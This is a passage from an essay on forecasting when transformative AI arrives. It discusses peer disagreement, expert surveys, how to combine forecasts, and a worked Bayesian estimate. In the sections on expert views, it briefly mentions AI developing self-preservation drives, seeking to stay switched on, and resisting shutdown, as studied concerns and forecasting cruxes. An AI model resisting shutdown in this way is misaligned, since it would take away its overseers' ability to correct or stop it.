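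Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that in each disagreement, one of them is 70% confident of being right. That friend would end up almost certain of being the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. Elga finds this absurd, and it is hard to see how a defender of the 70% could avoid this conclusion.

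The rule does allow for the circumstances of a disagreement. In an example that Elga credits to the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280. The first may stay confident, because people whose answers look insane to their friends have usually made a mistake. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and such disputes have gone either way in the past, neither has this reason for confidence. Believers in short timelines and sceptics often find each other's forecasts absurd, so neither side can stay confident for that reason alone.

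Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same data, and one gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even if the data clearly support 20% and the first person misread them. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. If they split the difference, they reach 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view even though both misread the evidence. Kelly proposes a "total evidence view" instead, in which both the opinions and the data behind them count.

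Philosophers haven't settled this disagreement either. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly and argues that something close to equal weight must be right. *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that the view has been received mostly negatively, but argues that it probably follows if evidence about our own fallibility should affect our beliefs at all.

For AI timelines, the two positions lead to compatible advice for different readers. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what a group of peers think should weigh their opinions equally. A reader who can't assess METR's data is nearly in that situation. But someone who has found a specific mistake, such as the misread column in the study of past AI predictions, doesn't have to give equal weight to the opinion of the person who made it.

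### Who counts as a peer

Elga notes that someone can be a peer in arithmetic but less than a peer on euthanasia. A forecast of transformative AI combines several subjects, so a person's opinion can deserve great weight on one part of it and little on another.

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work but have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or factories will adopt them. Economists know more about adoption and less about the systems. Superforecasters are practised at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, though they badly underestimated AI in 2022. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake. The most sensible approach is to ask each group about the step it understands best, then combine the answers.

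Even expertise in AI is uneven. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it.

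The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field suggests starting by explaining such concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would change anyone's mind. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, including at most ten or so safety researchers, mainly from one fellowship programme.

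### Why experts differ

If people disagreed mainly because they didn't know the other side's arguments, long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. The participants were eleven sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

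They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and half of those who lowered theirs credited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates changed so little.

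The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find before 2030 that AI could operate on its own in the outside world, including by resisting attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair who were 22.7 percentage points apart, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only 1.2 points. Much of the remaining disagreement came from general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

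The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So much of their dispute was about timing. However, the project studied catastrophe, and a person can expect AI to transform the world soon without expecting a catastrophe.

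In a three-hour written dialogue from 2023, also called *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and expected to roughly agree with Cotra if such models were basically right. Most of the 27-year gap between Cotra and Erdil therefore came from doubt about whether the model was right. All three said they would shorten their timelines substantially if AI got much better at transferring skills, for example by training on one kind of video game and then quickly learning another.

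*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the US economy both overall and in each scenario. Economists gave the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, an average chance of 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth around 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid.

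Karger and colleagues then split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts into its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

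Disagreement about what AI would do to the economy was more than fifty times as important as disagreement about how fast AI would improve. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people mainly disagree about the technology.

The result depends heavily on how little difference these economists expect AI to make. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The gap between 6.7% and 20% changes expected growth by about 0.13 points if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, but by more than 3.5 points if rapid progress means 30% growth. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the same scenario differently, and that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations.

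In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest effects: the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, ageing populations, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. These reasons concern the last step, from capable AI to a changed world, so someone who accepts them can still expect a superhuman AI researcher soon.

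### Two ways to combine forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 2%. The simple average is 26%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

combined odds = √(first odds × second odds)

A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds gives 1/49, and the square root is 1/7. Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 12.5%, about half the 26% that comes from averaging the two probabilities.

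The average is appropriate when one of the two has roughly the right picture of the world and you can't tell which. Each estimate then has an even chance of being the right one, so the probability is halfway between 50% and 2%, or 26%. The geometric mean is appropriate when both share the same picture but have misjudged the strength of the evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply, so it makes sense to average these errors by multiplying too.

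The two rules also treat new evidence differently. If evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 arrives, the forecasters move to 80% and 7.5%. The geometric mean gives 36% whether you combine their forecasts before or after the evidence arrives. The average gives 58% if you combine them before and 44% if you combine them after. The 44% is too low because it still weights the forecasters equally, though the first found the evidence less surprising and should now get more weight.

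Each rule has a weakness. The geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the sceptic says 0.01% instead of 2%, the combined figure falls from 12.5% to 1%, and a forecast of zero makes it zero. People often say "practically no chance" without considering whether they mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. That difference barely affects the average, but the average can be too moderate when forecasters hold separate evidence. The two people in the Aumann example should have gone from 31% and 25% to 57%, but both rules give about 28%. Karger and colleagues cite a proof of the general problem, that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one.

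### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord's Forethought essay applies similar reasoning to the whole timeline. Ord argues that to hold a narrow range of dates, you have to think your peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, although they do half the time. The experts' own ranges are also wide. Every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates covered at least 50 years.

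Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. Officials may treat it as permission to assume whichever plausible date they like. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't until the event is close.

Adopting a broad distribution can require sceptics to change their forecasts too. Someone sure that AI will arrive between 2050 and 2070 has to move some probability to the next ten years, just as someone sure of 2028 has to move some to the 2040s. The breadth also has to come from real doubt about the evidence. Kelly would point out that if a good argument rules out some dates, the fact that some people still believe in them isn't enough reason to keep them.

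### A complete judgement, step by step

The following example estimates the arrival date of transformative AI, which Ord defines as AI that at least doubles the rate of technological progress. The inputs are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

If the first year of AI research had a 1-in-120 chance of producing AGI, the method for setting a prior from years of failed effort gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The example first applies this prior to a superhuman AI researcher, which is a narrower achievement than AGI, so 5% may be somewhat low.

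The next question is how likely today's evidence would be if each arrival date were correct. That evidence includes fast-growing time horizons, the famous proofs and the faster progress at Anthropic. Considering it all together avoids counting the same improvement several times.

| Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Prior | Chance of today's evidence | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 2.6% | 60% | 31% |
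| 2032 to 2036 | 2.4% | 40% | 19% |
| 2037 to 2046 | 4.5% | 16% | 14% |
| Later or never | 90.5% | 2% | 36% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total of those products for all four rows. This gives a 50% chance within ten years. The most important input is the 2% in the bottom row. A sceptic who thinks AI could easily look this impressive while still being more than twenty years from replacing its own researchers might put 10% there, which would lower the ten-year figure to about 20%.

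**Disputed links.** A superhuman AI researcher might not transform the world quickly. Suppose the chance that transformation follows is 40% within the same period of the table, 70% by the end of the next period and 85% by the end of the one after. The chance of transformative AI is then 12% by the end of 2031, 29% by 2036 and 45% by 2046. Other routes, such as cheap AI that automates ordinary office work, might add one, three and five percentage points. A modest allowance for wars and other interruptions lowers the first two figures by about a point each, leaving 12%, 31% and 50%.

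The example now adds a believer in short timelines and a sceptic, both as well informed as the person making the judgement.

| By the end of | Own estimate | Believer | Sceptic | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 12% | 50% | 2% | 21% | 12% |
| 2036 | 31% | 75% | 8% | 38% | 33% |
| 2046 | 50% | 85% | 25% | 53% | 55% |

The rules differ most for the nearest date. The average is the better choice here because the camps mainly disagree about which picture of the world is right, as Erdil's doubt about the computing-power model illustrates. The last column suits a reader who thinks the camps differ only in how they read the same trend. The believer and the sceptic must also have formed their views independently of others in their camps, since adding ten people who copied one another would count one opinion ten times.

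After rounding, the probabilities are 20% by the end of 2031, 40% by 2036 and 55% by 2046, which leaves 45% for later dates or never. The median falls in the early 2040s, and the probability before the middle of 2029 is about 10%. Neither "short" nor "long" describes this timeline well, because its median is late but it gives substantial probability to the first five years.

### Signs that would move the estimate

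Three signs, each with a date, would change this forecast of a 20% chance by the end of 2031. The table shows the updated probability for each sign separately, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Sign | Chance of the sign if transformative AI arrives by 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | New probability if the sign appears | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a public model has a 50% time horizon above 300 hours | 65% | 30% | 35% | 11% |
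| By the end of 2028, outside evaluators find that AI has replaced the top researchers at a leading company | 65% | 15% | 52% | 9% |
| US labour productivity grows by more than 3% a year on average in 2028 and 2029 | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

The 300-hour mark separates the two main views of the trend. The longest time horizon would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027 if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, but about 100 hours if they double every seven months, the older rate. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected productivity growth of 3.2% by 2030 in the rapid scenario and 2.0% overall, so a figure above 3% would surprise most of them.

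The signs overlap, so a reader shouldn't multiply all three ratios together.

### Bets as a test of sincerity

Someone who gives an event a 50% chance should accept a bet that pays $200 if it happens and loses $100 if it doesn't. Refusing the bet suggests they don't quite believe the number. To bet, both sides must also define the event and the deadline, which exposes many disagreements about words.

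An ordinary bet works badly for transformative AI, though. A person who expects catastrophe can't collect the winnings, and a person who expects abundance thinks an extra $200 will hardly matter by then. Both would lose real money if wrong and gain almost nothing if right, so they can decline the bet and still sincerely believe their forecast.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first, for example by giving the believer $1,000 now in return for $1,500 at the end of 2031 if the world hasn't been transformed. A believer who puts the chance of transformation at 50% expects to repay $750 on average, while a sceptic who puts it at 2% expects to receive $1,470. Both should like the deal, but the sceptic has to trust the believer to pay in five years' time. The believer could borrow $1,000 from a bank at 8% interest and owe $1,469 after five years, almost the same as the $1,500 owed under the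 bet, so turning the bet down may show only that the believer doesn't want a loan.

Bets on nearer events avoid most of these problems. The two sides could bet on the 300-hour time horizon, and that bet would be settled while money still has its usual value. If they find that they agree about it, they will have learned that their dispute is about something else.

People also have a good reason to bet less than their own analysis implies. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil pointed to a rule from betting theory under which people defer partly to the market, because their own model may be wrong. Some people therefore try to infer a forecast of AI from financial markets. Erdil doubted that this works, because it is hard to say what prices would look like if investors expected AGI soon.

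### Preparing without believing

A person can prepare for an event and still think it probably won't happen. Homeowners insure against fires that most of them will never have. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $30 billion of damage if it arrived by then. The expected benefit is $3 billion, so the spending is worthwhile even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

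*Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives", and argues that the bar for taking such a grave risk seriously should be low. That is a reason to investigate and prepare, but it doesn't raise the probability that AI will come early. The cost of each preparation also matters. Extra savings are useful whether AI comes early or late, but emptying a pension could make sense only if it came early.

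Ord wants governments and universities to hedge more against early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the main technology and the US president may all be different, so plans tailored to today's situation could be useless. Projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students, would have time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

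One published reply to Ord accepts the broad distribution but argues that most people should still focus on short timelines, because their work would have more effect if AI comes early. Its reasons are that few people are preparing for an early arrival, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. It also argues that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early.

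Whether to favor work on early arrival depends on the size of its leverage. If early arrival has a 20% chance and each kind of work is useless in the other case, work on early arrival has to be more than four times as valuable as work on late arrival, when each is needed. At a 50% chance, it only has to be slightly more valuable. The reply's author gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, so this dispute about planning is partly a dispute about probability. If early work keeps half its value when AI comes late, as the reply's argument about transfer might suggest, it needs to be only about a third more valuable than work on late arrival, even at a 20% chance.

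These figures apply to society's effort as a whole, but individuals can specialise. A security engineer may do the most good by preparing for 2028 and a first-year doctoral student by preparing for 2038, even if both expect the same timeline.
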